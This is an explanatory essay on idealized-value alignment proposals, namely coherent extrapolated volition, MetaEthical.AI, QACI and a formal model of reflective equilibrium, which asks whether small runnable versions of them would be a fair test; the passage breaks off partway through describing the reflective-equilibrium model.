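# Running idealized-value proposals in miniature: what has been tried and whether the test is fair

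## What idealized-value proposals are and what it means to run one in miniature

An idealized-value proposal holds that an AI system, or a moral theory, should take guidance from what people would value if they knew more, reasoned better or reflected more, rather than from what they want now. The idea is much older than AI. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) traces one line of it back to John Stuart Mill, who judged which of two options is better for a person by asking which they would prefer after full acquaintance with both. Other philosophers, including Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt and John Rawls, later elaborated or endorsed similar accounts. In AI safety, the best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 to specify what a machine far more capable than people should try to do.

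Most of the literature on idealized-value proposals consists of definitions, examples and objections. That is normal for philosophy, but less satisfactory for a proposal that somebody may one day have to program. This raises the question of whether anyone can run one at small scale and examine the results.

### Why actual wishes make a poor guide

A person's actual desires can be a poor guide to what would benefit them. The simplest cause is false belief. Sobel describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would be unhappy. Lack of experience can have a similar effect, as when someone who has never tasted pineapple has no desire for it but would love it.

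People also misread their own desires. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) cites a 2005 experiment in which Johansson and colleagues asked participants to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, secretly handed them the other photograph and asked for their reasons. Very few noticed the swap, and the rest explained a preference they had never expressed, for instance by praising a smile when the face they had chosen was solemn. Desires can conflict, and people have desires about their desires. Mary, for example, wants cake but wishes she did not.

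A friend can usually work around all this, but a powerful and literal-minded machine might not. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a machine that aims to satisfy human desires as fully as possible, and suggest that it could do better by rewiring people to be content lying quietly on the ground than by building a world that suits them. They recommend looking at the values people would have if they knew more and had more of the desires they want to have.

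That recommendation is an example of a wider strategy that Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* calls indirect normativity. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 14*, the designer specifies a way of finding out what people value instead of listing the values, and so leaves the hard intellectual work to the AI. A reader commenting on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that philosophers usually use ideal-adviser theories to say what is good, while a proposal like CEV has to be close enough to a specification for programmers to implement, if only by teaching it to an AI over time.

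### What coherent extrapolated volition asks for

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside. It is in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B, even though he asks for box A. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) extends this idea to all of humanity and adds eight conditions. Yudkowsky admits that their wording is poetic and explains it phrase by phrase.

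Four of the conditions change the people. "Knew more" corrects errors of fact, like Fred's about the box. "Thought faster" adds time and brainpower. A person who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would, after another week of thought, see and prefer a way that needs three ropes and a teddy bear. "Were more the people we wished we were" draws on people's hopes for themselves. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill a man named Steve and says that he is protecting others. His real motive is hatred, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes one day to hate nobody. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. "Had grown up farther together" requires the model to include people's influence on one another, since nobody means the person who would emerge from years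 alone in a padded cell.

Two more conditions govern what the machine does with the results. Where the extrapolation diverges, because humanity's future hangs on decisions it has not yet made, the machine should leave options open. And it should act where wishes "cohere rather than interfere", which is not a matter of counting heads: a weak and confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%. Preventing something should take less agreement than bringing about something specific. (Later in the same essay Yudkowsky demotes these rules about influence from the starting design to a possible extra, one of several places where the text revises itself.)

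The remaining two phrases apply the procedure to itself. "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" has the machine check whether Fred wants a given desire to count before working out what follows from it. "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" allows the procedure to rewrite or replace itself. This is why Yudkowsky calls CEV an initial dynamic, a starting procedure for finding out what procedure people would want.

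He also offers three measures of how much to rely on an extrapolation, and calls them ad hoc. Spread is unpredictability, as when a person has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when the person would refuse the banana if they got it and complain if they didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are today. At short distances they would readily agree, at longer ones they would first need a lot of education and argument, and at the extreme they wouldn't understand the result at all.

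The essay does not explain how to build any of this, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. In his later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he reduces the individual part to three improvements (more knowledge, more consideration of arguments and more self-knowledge) and advises against making CEV the goal of the first advanced AI. Later papers still use CEV as a reference point. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, treat it as a precursor of their programme but do not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that CEV "requires solving the whole extrapolation problem".

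### A toy with four parts

A toy implementation is a simplified version of a scheme that people can carry out and whose output they can inspect. For an idealized-value proposal, it needs starting values, an idealizing operation that turns them into improved ones, an output, and a check on the output. The idealizing operation could be a few lines of code, a weekend of discussion among citizens, or a prompt to a language model. It cannot be CEV itself if Yudkowsky was right that only a generally intelligent AI, and no ordinary program, could extrapolate anyone's volition.

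Fred will serve for an example small enough to work by hand. Suppose he believes that box A holds the diamond, and suppose he has two desires. He wants to take box A, because it holds the diamond. He also wants to give his prize to his sister, and this desire rests on no belief about boxes. The idealizing operation consists of three instructions:

1. Replace each false belief with the true one.
2. Wherever a desire rested on a belief that has gone, redirect the desire to whatever now fits the same description.
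3. Repeat until a complete pass changes nothing.

On the first pass, Fred comes to believe that the diamond is in box B. He wanted box A under the description "the box that holds the diamond", which now fits box B, so he wants box B. His desire about his sister does not change. The second pass changes nothing, so the procedure stops. In the output, Fred takes box B and gives the diamond to his sister, and anyone can check this result by opening the box.

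| Part | Fred and the boxes | CEV |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | Two desires, each with a note of any belief behind it | The minds of living people, in as much detail as the task needs |
| Idealizing operation | Correct the belief and redirect the desire that rested on it | More knowledge, more thought, self-improvement, growing up together |
| Output | Take box B, give the diamond to the sister | Whatever wishes converge and cohere, possibly a new procedure |
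| Check | Open the box | Perhaps a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the outcome and answers yes or no |

The example is easy because it omits nearly everything that makes the problem hard. Somebody outside the procedure supplied both the truth about the boxes and the note that ties each desire to a belief. The experiment with the swapped photographs suggests that people could not reliably write such notes about themselves. Fred also has no wishes about his own desires, no conflict between his two desires, no neighbours, and nothing to think through.

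More fundamentally, the diamond example omits any change in Fred's goal. He wants a diamond throughout, and the idealization only corrects his mistake about how to get it. The killing of Steve is different because the idealization has to favor one part of Fred over another. In a still harder case, Yudkowsky makes Fred a hunter-gatherer and asks what code he would want for a friendly AI. That Fred would need years of education and answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and the different people he might become along the way would probably write different programs.

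### What a run can show

At the least, a run shows that a scheme is specified well enough for someone else to follow. Yudkowsky requires CEV's starting procedure to be "well-defined in an engineering sense", and Arbital likewise says that a designer cannot simply tell a machine to compute what is right, but must give it "an actual computable question". Even in the case of Fred, the phrase "knew more" does not settle what happens to a desire when the belief behind it is removed. The second instruction redirects the desire to box B. Another programmer might have deleted the desire, and that program would also have run, but it would have left Fred with no wish for any box. The programmer makes this choice, and it goes unnoticed until somebody has to write the instruction down.

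Being executable is an easy requirement to meet, though. Yudkowsky remarks that one could apply the label "volition-extrapolating dynamic" to a process that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves. Such a process could run if it had a fixed code for the leaves.

A run can also show whether a scheme stops, whether the order of its steps changes the result, and whether different people end up in agreement. Yudkowsky suggests asking what definition of wisdom a person would choose after learning more, then asking the wiser person the same question, and repeating this until the answers settle. It is not known whether they would. He would permit a different order of evaluation if the first produced nothing coherent, so he accepts that order might matter. He also allows that humanity may turn out to want nothing coherent. Muehlhauser and Helm list the extent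 of convergence among their unanswered questions, along with which algorithm to use and whether any computer could finish the job. Some of these procedures aim at what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, a settled state in which a person's judgments and general principles fit together after each has been adjusted to the other. Formal models of this state exist.

Arithmetic is sometimes enough to show that a proposal would behave badly. Bostrom proposed handling disagreement between ethical theories by bargaining in an imaginary parliament. In the original version, each member's fallback is a random chance of becoming dictator. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with seeing what follows if 1% of the members sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, where the best outcome is worth +1 and the hell −100. An ordinary member who refuses to bargain can then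 expect at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. Since this is worse than an outcome worth 0, the 1% can demand the entire future in return for doing no harm. Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to abandon the random-dictator starting point.

The result carries over to a full-sized parliament because it depends only on the fallback rule and the lopsided stakes, and a large parliament could have both. Fred halted after two passes, but he had only one belief to correct, so we can't infer that a full-sized version would halt. A toy version's behaviour carries over only if the proposal it stands for also has the feature that produced the behaviour.

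It is much harder to learn from a run whether anyone should defer to the output. Fred's check worked because the diamond was in one of the boxes before the procedure started. If idealized wishes are what make something good for a person, as many of the philosophers in this tradition hold, there is no independent fact to check the output against. Sobel reports an objection that the philosopher David Enoch built on this point. People charge a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, nobody would have a reason to improve the watch. Enoch concludes that people who ground value in desires have no good reason to idealize those desires, except to get the answers they already believe in.

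Sobel replies that the reason for idealizing is to give a person an accurate idea of what each option would be like. He compares it to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, in which the testers clean the palate between samples, vary the order, and can also run the test blind. If he is right, we can judge a toy version by how well it informs people, without knowing the correct values beforehand. That answers a good part of Enoch's worry about tastes. It is less clear how the approach would work for Fred's conflict with himself over Steve, because accurate information about the options does not obviously settle which part of him should win.

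A human judge at the end of the process could not reliably tell whether the outcome is good. Yudkowsky's general safety rule is to trust nothing until it has visibly worked better than its makers do, and he considers a Last Judge who would inspect the extrapolated outcome and could stop the machine. He also asks what Americans in 1800 would have thought of the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A judge today might likewise recoil from an improvement and veto it. Yudkowsky claims no moral authority for CEV's output and says he would be under no obligation to change his opinions to match it.

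The demand for a toy implementation can therefore be weak or strong. In the weak version, a successful toy counts in a proposal's favour, but how much it counts depends on the claim at issue. The fact that a program runs is good evidence that the author left no step undefined, but almost no evidence that people should obey the result. In the strong version, the lack of a toy counts against a proposal even if nobody has found a fault in the definition. Someone can accept the weak version and reject the strong one, which also assumes that a toy would probably exist by now if the proposal allowed one. That assumption is plausible if capable people have tried to build the scheme and failed, but if nobody has tried, the toy may be missing only because of a lack of interest.

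## Definitions written for an unlimited computer: MetaEthical.AI and QACI

Fred's choice of box took three instructions, which a person can carry out with a pencil. Two projects have tried to write out a whole idealized-value proposal with comparable precision, starting from the physics of a brain or a world and ending with a goal that a machine could act on. June Ku wrote MetaEthical.AI as program code and summarised it in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019). QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval) is a set of mathematical definitions. Tamsin Leake and Julia Persson worked them out in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* at Orthogonal, an AI alignment research organisation.

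MetaEthical.AI and QACI are both unbounded definitions, meaning they assume unlimited computing power or complete information. An unbounded definition is also an executable specification if it spells out every step, so that a computer with enough resources could run it.

### Defining a goal without calculating it

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog post about Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, uses a comparison with prime numbers to suggest how a definition could be useful even if no real computer could run it. Let n be the number of primes below 2^(2^100). This defines n exactly, although no computer could count that far. Mathematicians can still estimate n, because the prime number theorem implies that roughly one in every 10^30 numbers below the limit is prime.

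In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined a goal for an AI in a similar way. His definition takes a mathematical model of one person's brain and places the modelled person in a simulated environment to reflect for centuries on what is good. The goal is whatever utility function the person ends up with, meaning a rule that scores each outcome by how good it is. Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but to his knowledge it was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions.

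The machine would only need to reason about how the centuries of simulated thought would probably end, without running them. Christiano hoped that because people can do some of this reasoning, an AI as smart as people could do it too. In the discussion of his post, one reader was less sure, because a machine that found no shortcut might consume the universe to get the computing power for the full calculation. Another asked how anyone could know that the chosen person was intelligent enough, since a village fool would fail. The comparison with primes is weakest when it comes to estimating the result, because a theorem gives a good estimate for primes and nobody has anything like it for where a person's values would settle after five hundred years.

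*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* also objects that any simplification in the model of the brain becomes a decision about ethics. Hunger makes people less charitable and less clear-headed, which is a reason to leave it out, but the capacity to suffer also contributes to their empathy, which is a reason to keep it in. Somebody must also decide whose brain to use, at what age, in what surroundings and for how long. The blog post predicts that the result would depend heavily on each of these choices. That prediction is a guess, but a toy version could test it by changing one choice at a time.

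### How MetaEthical.AI gets from a brain to its values

Ku's main complaint about Christiano's design is that it simulates the entire person. The simulation includes the person's biases as well as their reasoning, and over the centuries the simulated people might stagnate, go subtly insane in their strange surroundings, or turn into different people. In the discussion of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (2021), Ku argues for extrapolating only from a person's reasoning about values.

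MetaEthical.AI takes as input a complete causal model of the world and a similar model of each adult brain in it. A causal model records how each variable depends on the others, so it can be used to work out what would happen if someone changed one of them. Ku takes this idea from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

The program searches the model of a brain for the brain's decision algorithm, which describes the same system in terms of beliefs and preferences. This requires a translation from brain states to decision states. For example, just before Fred reaches for box A, one can run the modelled neurons and translate the result into a decision, or translate the starting state into "wants the diamond, thinks it is in box A" and work out the decision from there. A translation qualifies only if both routes always lead to the same decision.

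That condition leaves too many candidates. A giant table of every brain state and its response could pass if somebody labelled its entries as beliefs and desires. Ku therefore prefers algorithms that compress the brain's behaviour into a much shorter description, have coherent probabilities, choose sensible means to their ends, and explain as much of the brain as possible. Ku also uses the philosophers' term "charity", which means interpreting people as being as reasonable as the evidence allows.

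The program then has to establish what the beliefs and desires are about. A commenter on Ku's 2021 talk gave the example of a thermostat in which a metal spring opens and closes a switch. Whether it aims to warm or cool the room depends on whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. If people are like thermostats, a model of the brain alone would not reveal what they want. Ku replied that the simplest systems refer only to their own sensory states, but that a more complex brain can refer to outside things because it reasons about causes. Its behaviour is better explained by a thought like "the cause of this and that sensory state" than by the sensory state alone. The model of the world then determines what that cause is. This matters for combining people's values later, since two people's desires are comparable only if they are about the same world.

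At this stage the program has a person's preferences, including their mistakes and grudges. Ku's idealizing operation relies on higher-order preferences, which concern what to value or how to decide rather than what to do. Ku first tried to extract these preferences and apply them directly, but came to think that the brain is too messy for that. The 2019 version simulates all possible continuations of a person (the ways they might go on from here) and combines their utility functions. A continuation gets more weight if its decisions about values satisfy the person's higher-order preferences, if it remains the same agent in the relevant sense, and if it is likely.

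An example from Yudkowsky's essay shows how much the weights can matter. Fred hates Steve and plans to kill him, but believes that hatred never justifies killing. The numbers below are illustrative, and plain multiplication replaces Ku's more complicated formula.

| What becomes of Fred | Fit with his own standards | Same agent | Likelihood | Weight | Wants Steve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He reflects and gives up the hatred | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.216 | Alive |
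| The hatred hardens | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.054 | Dead |
| A head injury gives him a stranger's character | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | Dead |

Going by likelihood alone, Fred has a 70% chance of ending up wanting Steve dead. With all three factors included, 79% of the weight falls on the Fred who wants Steve alive. But this depends on the standards Fred began with. If he believed above all that a man must never give up a grudge, the scores for fit in the first two rows would swap, the weights would become 0.024 and 0.486, and the idealized Fred would want Steve dead. Ku accepts this dependence. The program identifies a person's higher-order standards and is neutral about their content, although Ku suspects that in humans they amount to some form of reflective equilibrium and expects them to overlap a good deal.

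One reader asked how to tell a distortion from a value, since one person's bias may be another person's taste. Ku defines a distortion as any change in values that does not come from satisfying the person's higher-order standards, such as a change due to noise or mere association. This definition is clear, but another reader pointed out that status games may make many people want to freeze their moral views against further reflection. Ku answered that the algorithm avoids such distortions and follows only correct reasoning. That works if the wish to freeze is a by-product of status-seeking, but if refusing to reconsider is among a person's own highest standards, the definition does not count the refusal as a distortion. We would need a detailed model of real people to know which is more common.

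Finally, a social welfare function (a rule for combining many people's preferences into one) turns the idealized utility functions into a goal for the AI. Ku describes this step as choosing a center of gravity among them.

### What Ku's tests covered

Ku wrote the definitions in setlX, a little-known programming language based on set theory. The code is almost as compact as ordinary mathematics, and Ku could check it for bugs with a compiler and try out functions in a console. Ku summarizes the project as "AIXI for Friendliness". AIXI is a theoretical model of an ideal agent that no real computer could run.

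Writing the code exposed gaps. Early on, Ku often expected a component to be easy to define, then found that it needed more philosophical work. Over time the remaining gaps became technical, until Ku could find none. Ku then began writing automated tests, which run a procedure on a known input and compare the result with the expected one. The tests uncovered more bugs, but most were minor, and Ku thought a sympathetic programmer could probably have worked out what the code was meant to do. Ku estimated that about 42% of the procedures had a test, mostly the easier ones with simple cases, and thought the rest probably still had many bugs.

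Parts of MetaEthical.AI have therefore run. The tests are good evidence that those parts do what Ku intended in the cases tried, but have no bearing on whether the intention was right or which values the complete program would attribute to anyone.

A commenter predicted that some of the functions would require computations that nobody knows how to do, such as the step that maps each brain to the values of its rational self. Ku asked for a specific function. The only uncomputable part Ku knew of was Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. No method can find this length for all data, because no method can always tell whether a shorter program that is still running will eventually stop and produce the data. Ku proposed using a finite approximation instead. (One could, for example, consider only programs up to a certain length and stop each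 after a fixed time.) Ku said everything else should be computable, even if its complexity was "super-duper exponentially exponential".

When asked further whether the code assumed emulations of whole human brains, Ku agreed that it more or less did. The program takes the models of the world and the brains as parameters. Both sides had a point, because the code specifies what to do with the models but not how to obtain them, which a neuroscientist would probably consider the harder part.

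Ku's definitions examine a brain's responses to all possible inputs, which takes more computation than it may seem. Suppose a brain had only 10 inputs, each either on or off, and we followed it for 10 steps. There would be 2^10 = 1,024 combinations at each step, and so (2^10)^10 = 2^100 sequences, or about 10^30. A computer that checked a billion billion sequences per second would need about 40,000 years to check them all. A human brain has far more than 10 inputs, as the optic nerve alone has around a million fibres.

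The number of possible translations to search grows even faster. A brain made of 10 on-off parts has 1,024 possible states. If a decision algorithm has just four states, there are 4^1,024 ways to assign one of them to each brain state, which is more than 10^616. A good programmer would find ways to skip most of these, but Ku's code only defines the right answer, without giving an efficient way to find it.

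### How QACI finds a person in the mathematics

QACI goes back to consulting a whole person, as Christiano's proposal did, but nobody has to supply a model of the person's brain. A program generates a large random file, the question, and sends it to a user's computer. The user thinks about it for a day and sends back another file, the answer. The AI does nothing until the answer arrives, then pursues a goal that depends on what the user would have answered if the question had been different.

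Leake's immediate inspiration was PreDCA, a proposal for inferring a user's utility function mathematically. QACI's format is closer to a later definition by Christiano, in Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*. There too, the question and the answer are files of at most a gigabyte each. A person has a few days to produce the answer and may consult their own considered answers to further questions.

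The hard part is specifying mathematically which file, which user and which day are meant. Leake and Persson start with all the universes that a quantum computer could simulate, and give more weight to those with simpler starting states. Our own world, including the question file, should be among them. To find the file, the definition considers pairs of programs. One program splits the state of a world into the file and everything else. The other recombines them, and can also insert a different file of the same length. For every possible replacement, extracting the file after the insertion must give back exactly the file that was inserted.

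This is easier to see in a world of eight cells, 01 00 01 00. The first two cells hold the question. The user is a rule that reads the question as a binary number, adds one, and writes the answer in the last two cells, so the question 01 gets the answer 10. To find out what the user would have answered to the question 10, we put 10 in the first two cells and run the rule again, which gives 11. But the fifth and sixth cells also contain 01. If we mistook them for the question and put 10 there, the user would still read 01 and answer 10, so we wouldn't learn how it answers the question 10.

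A file of two bits matches a random place in memory one time in four. A file of 1,000 random bits does so with a probability of 2^-1000, about 10^-301, which is why the question should be long and random. That takes care of accidental matches but not of deliberate copies. If a powerful system later made its own copy of the file, the definition might locate that copy and consult the wrong "user". Leake and Persson therefore choose the states that are closest in time among those where the programs work. They then weight each location roughly as follows:

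weight = simplicity of the two programs × shared past ÷ running time

"Shared past" measures how much history the altered world has in common with the original, so a replacement should change the file and as little else as possible. Two more files of observations, one from before the question and one from after it, help establish where events happen and in what order.

The answer to a hypothetical question has to be found differently, because nobody knows its content in advance. Each answer must carry a signature, a string of bits calculated from the question and answer together, and the definition searches the future of the altered world for data with a valid signature. The signature has to take a lot of computation to calculate. Otherwise one of the extracting programs might produce a signed answer that no human wrote. One reader could see no purpose in this unorthodox use of cryptography.

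A day is not long enough to work out what humanity should want, so QACI chains the intervals together. In Leake's original version, the first hypothetical user receives a request for a utility function that represents human values. Each later user receives the previous answer and tries to improve it, until one of them gives an answer that begins with an agreed phrase, followed by a definition in formal mathematics. A chain of 365,000 intervals would contain a thousand years of work, although nobody in it would experience more than one day. Every user is the same person on the same morning, who remembers nothing of the earlier intervals and knows about them only from the file. The file can contain software, and users can request more complicated arrangements, such as fifty chains that start from different prompts and one more that combines their results. Orthogonal's index of the research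 lists this under the implementation of CEV or of a long reflection (an extended period of thought about values).

The formal version begins with a request such as "return a good scoring of actions". Leake and Persson treat the answer as a mathematical expression, which can refer to further hypothetical questions and must give each action open to the AI a score between 0 and 1. The AI looks for the action with the highest score, returns it and halts. In *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, Leake expects this single action to be building and launching a better AI.

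The real user sees random data, but the hypothetical user sees a request in plain English. Christiano noticed a similar problem in his own scheme. Someone who flips 100,000 coins and finds that they spell out a meaningful question about scientific method may well conclude that something suspicious is going on. He hoped people would still behave sensibly, but thought this was hard to predict and "essentially impossible to test". A QACI user who knew the plan would realise at once that the day was hypothetical. It is hard to say whether they would then work more carefully than usual or panic.

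### Why the weights might land in the wrong place

*a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, an earlier and shorter version, lists ways the scheme could fail. For example, most of the pairs of programs might return garbage for altered worlds, and this garbage might drown out the user's real answers. One program could store the new file where its partner will find it but the user never looks. The pair would pass the test of inserting and extracting, but the user would still be answering the old question.

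A made-up example shows how this could happen. In the simplicity measure that Leake and Persson suggest, each extra bit of a program's length divides its weight by four. Suppose that the shortest correct pair takes 100 bits, and that a million wrong pairs take 105 bits each and do equally well on everything else. Each wrong pair has 1/1,024 of the correct pair's weight, but together they outweigh it by almost a thousand to one. The whole proposal depends on the real numbers, which nobody knows.

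An ordinary computer could not calculate the answer, however long it ran. The earlier sketch calls its formula "highly uncomputable", and the later definitions still refer to the set of programs that always halt, which no program can identify in general. A powerful AI is instead meant to make good guesses. Leake defends this by asking whether Shinji, a character in the dialogue, is more likely to be thinking about his father or about the pope's uncle. A literal calculation would have to simulate the history of the universe up to Shinji, but his friends can guess easily. Another character objects that they can guess only because they are human like him. The reply is that an AI could ask humans for help if it needed to.

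The example shows that people can sometimes answer a question when they have no hope of doing the literal calculation. However, Shinji's friends know him, have seen what he thinks about on other days, and can ask him afterwards. An AI guessing how a chain of 365,000 imaginary days ends would have no earlier chains to learn from and nobody to ask. A small error in predicting one day could also affect every day that follows. The users can check one another's work, so they might catch such errors, but they might also pass them on. A toy version with a few dozen short intervals could begin to measure this.

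### What the smallest versions would contain

A fair toy version of MetaEthical.AI would have to find the preferences without being told them. A programmer could take a simple decision rule, build a "brain" of three on-off parts that follows it, give the program only the wiring, and see whether it recovers the rule. Three parts have eight possible states, so there are 4^8 = 65,536 ways to translate them into four decision states. With three inputs over three steps, there are 2^9 = 512 sequences to check for each translation. That makes about 34 million checks, which a laptop can easily run. The toy brain also needs at least one preference about its own preferences, since the idealizing operation would otherwise have nothing to work with, and three parts may be too few to hold one. To cover the rest of the scheme, the programmer would have to add a source of distortion and a second brain with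 different preferences.

The eight-cell world already has a question, a user and a replacement, but the location of the question was given in advance. A fair toy version of QACI would search for that location among short programs, in a world that contains both an accidental match and a deliberate copy. It would also chain at least two intervals. The result would be simple to check, because the programmer can change the question by hand in such a small world and watch what the user does. The most informative output would be the share of the weight on the correct location.

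Ku's automated tests are the closest thing to a toy version that either project has described. In 2021 Ku still described a scaled-down version as future work, and expected it to use heuristics and data about people's behaviour instead of direct data from brains. Orthogonal's index has headings for the location problem, the formal goal and the metaethics of QACI, but none for an implementation, though one may exist elsewhere.

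A reader of Orthogonal's account of its strategy asked to see QACI applied to possibly easier problems, such as building an AI that maximises the number of diamonds. The reply was that diamonds are harder, because maximising them requires a definition of "diamond" that survives any change in the AI's understanding of physics, whereas a unique string of data is easier to point to. According to the same reply, QACI now scores actions rather than whole worlds, which should allow a weaker AI to produce something modest, such as written advice. The definition would be no smaller, however, so even a weak AI would have to guess at a sum over all computable universes. Shrinking the universe to a few cells would avoid that problem without requiring a definition of "diamond".

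### Faults that readers can find on paper

A specification can be useful before anyone runs it because readers can find its errors, as one did with Ku's outline. Its social welfare function ranked outcomes from best to worst without measuring how far apart they were. The reader asked how the AI would choose between the middle of three outcomes for certain and a gamble with an even chance of the best or the worst. If the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst 0, the gamble is worth 0.5. The AI should then take the middle outcome if it is worth 0.9 and gamble if it is worth 0.1, but the ranking is the same in both cases. Ku called this a "nice catch" and planned to have people's preferences cover gambles as well as outcomes.

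The same reader noticed that the compromise between people could depend on how finely the model divides up the world. Suppose the distance between two rankings is the number of swaps of neighbouring outcomes needed to turn one into the other. If one person ranks three outcomes A, B, C and another ranks them B, C, A, the distance is two. If everybody then agrees that B and C are really the same outcome, the distance is one. Neither person wants anything different, but the center of gravity between them may move. Ku replied that the first version assumed somebody had supplied the right way of dividing up the world.

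Faults like these would be hard to find in the phrase "had grown up farther together", since a defender could always say that it meant something else. In this respect Ku's and Leake's work improves on the essay that inspired so much of the field, even if neither scheme ever runs. But QACI is less complete than its notation suggests. Leake and Persson simply posit several components, including the function that produces signatures, and they put a question mark on their two candidate rules for combining scores. A programmer would still have to choose between averaging the scores and a form of bargaining meant to limit threats, and the choice could change which action is selected.

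Reading a specification is a poor way to discover what it would produce. Orthogonal's standard for a goal is that an oracle with unlimited computing power, given that goal, would take desirable actions. Since nobody can consult such an oracle, the case for QACI rests on arguments about what a person would do over a very long series of imaginary days. Similarly, nobody has seen the values MetaEthical.AI would attribute to even one person. The flaw in Ku's rankings was visible because it appeared with three outcomes. A mistake in the weighting of continuations might appear only when there are millions of them, and readers could miss it for years if it were in the 58% of procedures that have no test.

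## Simulating how one reasoner reaches reflective equilibrium

No computer could run MetaEthical.AI or QACI in full, but an ordinary one can simulate one person bringing their judgments and principles into agreement, which is a much smaller idealization. Nelson Goodman described this method in the 1950s as a way of justifying rules of inference. John Rawls applied it to justice and called the end state reflective equilibrium. If Ku is right that people's own higher-order standards amount to some form of this method, a working model of it would cover part of what MetaEthical.AI needs.

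In the usual description of reflective equilibrium, a person starts with some views on a topic and looks for a few principles that explain them. They then change the views that do not fit, look for better principles, and continue until the views and principles agree. Critics have objected that this description is loose enough to permit almost any conclusion, and some doubt that there is a consistent idea behind it. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) responded in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* by writing the method down as a formal model and running it on a computer with an imaginary reasoner.

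Paul Thagard's earlier computational approach to coherence sorts claims into accepted and rejected ones so as to respect as many links of support and conflict between them as possible. Yilmaz and colleagues' 2017 computer model of reflective equilibrium also centres on coherence. Beisbart and colleagues object that these models do not separate a person's judgments from the theory that explains them, and so leave out the process of adjusting each to fit the other.

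### Sentences, commitments and theories

The model represents a topic as a pool of sentences and their negations. The modeller supplies the logical links between the sentences, and the pool and the links stay fixed during a run. The main example has seven sentences, which Beisbart and colleagues leave as abstract symbols. The readings below are invented, but they fit the original links.

| No. | Invented reading | If 1 is true | If 2 is true |
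|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One must always do what saves the most lives | – | False |
| 2 | One must never kill | False | – |
| 3 | A scarce drug should go to five patients rather than to one | True | Open |
| 4 | One should turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one | True | False |
| 5 | It is wrong to kill five people to save one | True | True |
| 6 | It is wrong to push a man in front of the trolley to save five | False | True |
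| 7 | It is wrong to kill one stranger to save another | Open | True |

The reasoner's commitments are the sentences they currently accept. They can accept a sentence, reject it or have no view, so seven sentences allow 3^7 = 2,187 sets of commitments. A commitment may be a general principle or a verdict on a case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes Rawls as saying that people have considered judgments at all levels of generality.

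A theory is a set of sentences that serve as principles, and its content is everything that follows from them. A theory must be free of contradictions. The reasoner's commitments may not include both a sentence and its negation, but they may contain a less obvious contradiction, such as "never kill" together with turning the trolley. Freivogel counts 1,163 consistent theories for this example in the doctoral thesis *Virtuously Circular* (2023).

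### Scoring a view

The model scores every combination of commitments and theory on three desiderata: account, systematicity and faithfulness. In the formulas below, n is the number of sentences, not counting negations (7 here).

Account measures how well the theory matches the commitments. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply adds one penalty point, and each consequence of the theory that the reasoner has not yet accepted adds 0.3.

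account = 1 − (penalty points ÷ n)²

Systematicity is high when a few principles imply a lot. The principles themselves count among the sentences that the theory implies.

systematicity = 1 − ((number of principles − 1) ÷ number of sentences implied)²

Faithfulness measures how well the reasoner preserves its starting commitments. The score falls by one point for each starting commitment that the reasoner has dropped or reversed, and new commitments do not lower it.

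faithfulness = 1 − (penalty points ÷ n)²

One reason to include faithfulness is that the starting judgments may have some credibility of their own. Another is that they define the topic, so a reasoner who abandoned all of them might have changed the subject.

The achievement function combines the three scores. In the main example it is:

overall score = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

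Because of the squares, each further departure lowers faithfulness by more than the one before, which matters in the worked example. The first starting judgment that the reasoner gives up lowers faithfulness by 1/49, the second by another 3/49 and the third by another 5/49.

### Two rules and a stopping point

The reasoner begins with the starting commitments and an arbitrary theory, then alternates between two rules:

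1. Keep the commitments and adopt the theory that gives the highest overall score.
2. Keep the theory and adopt the commitments that give the highest overall score.

If the current theory or set of commitments ties for best, the reasoner keeps it. Otherwise, the reasoner breaks ties at random. The process stops at a fixed point, where neither rule changes anything.

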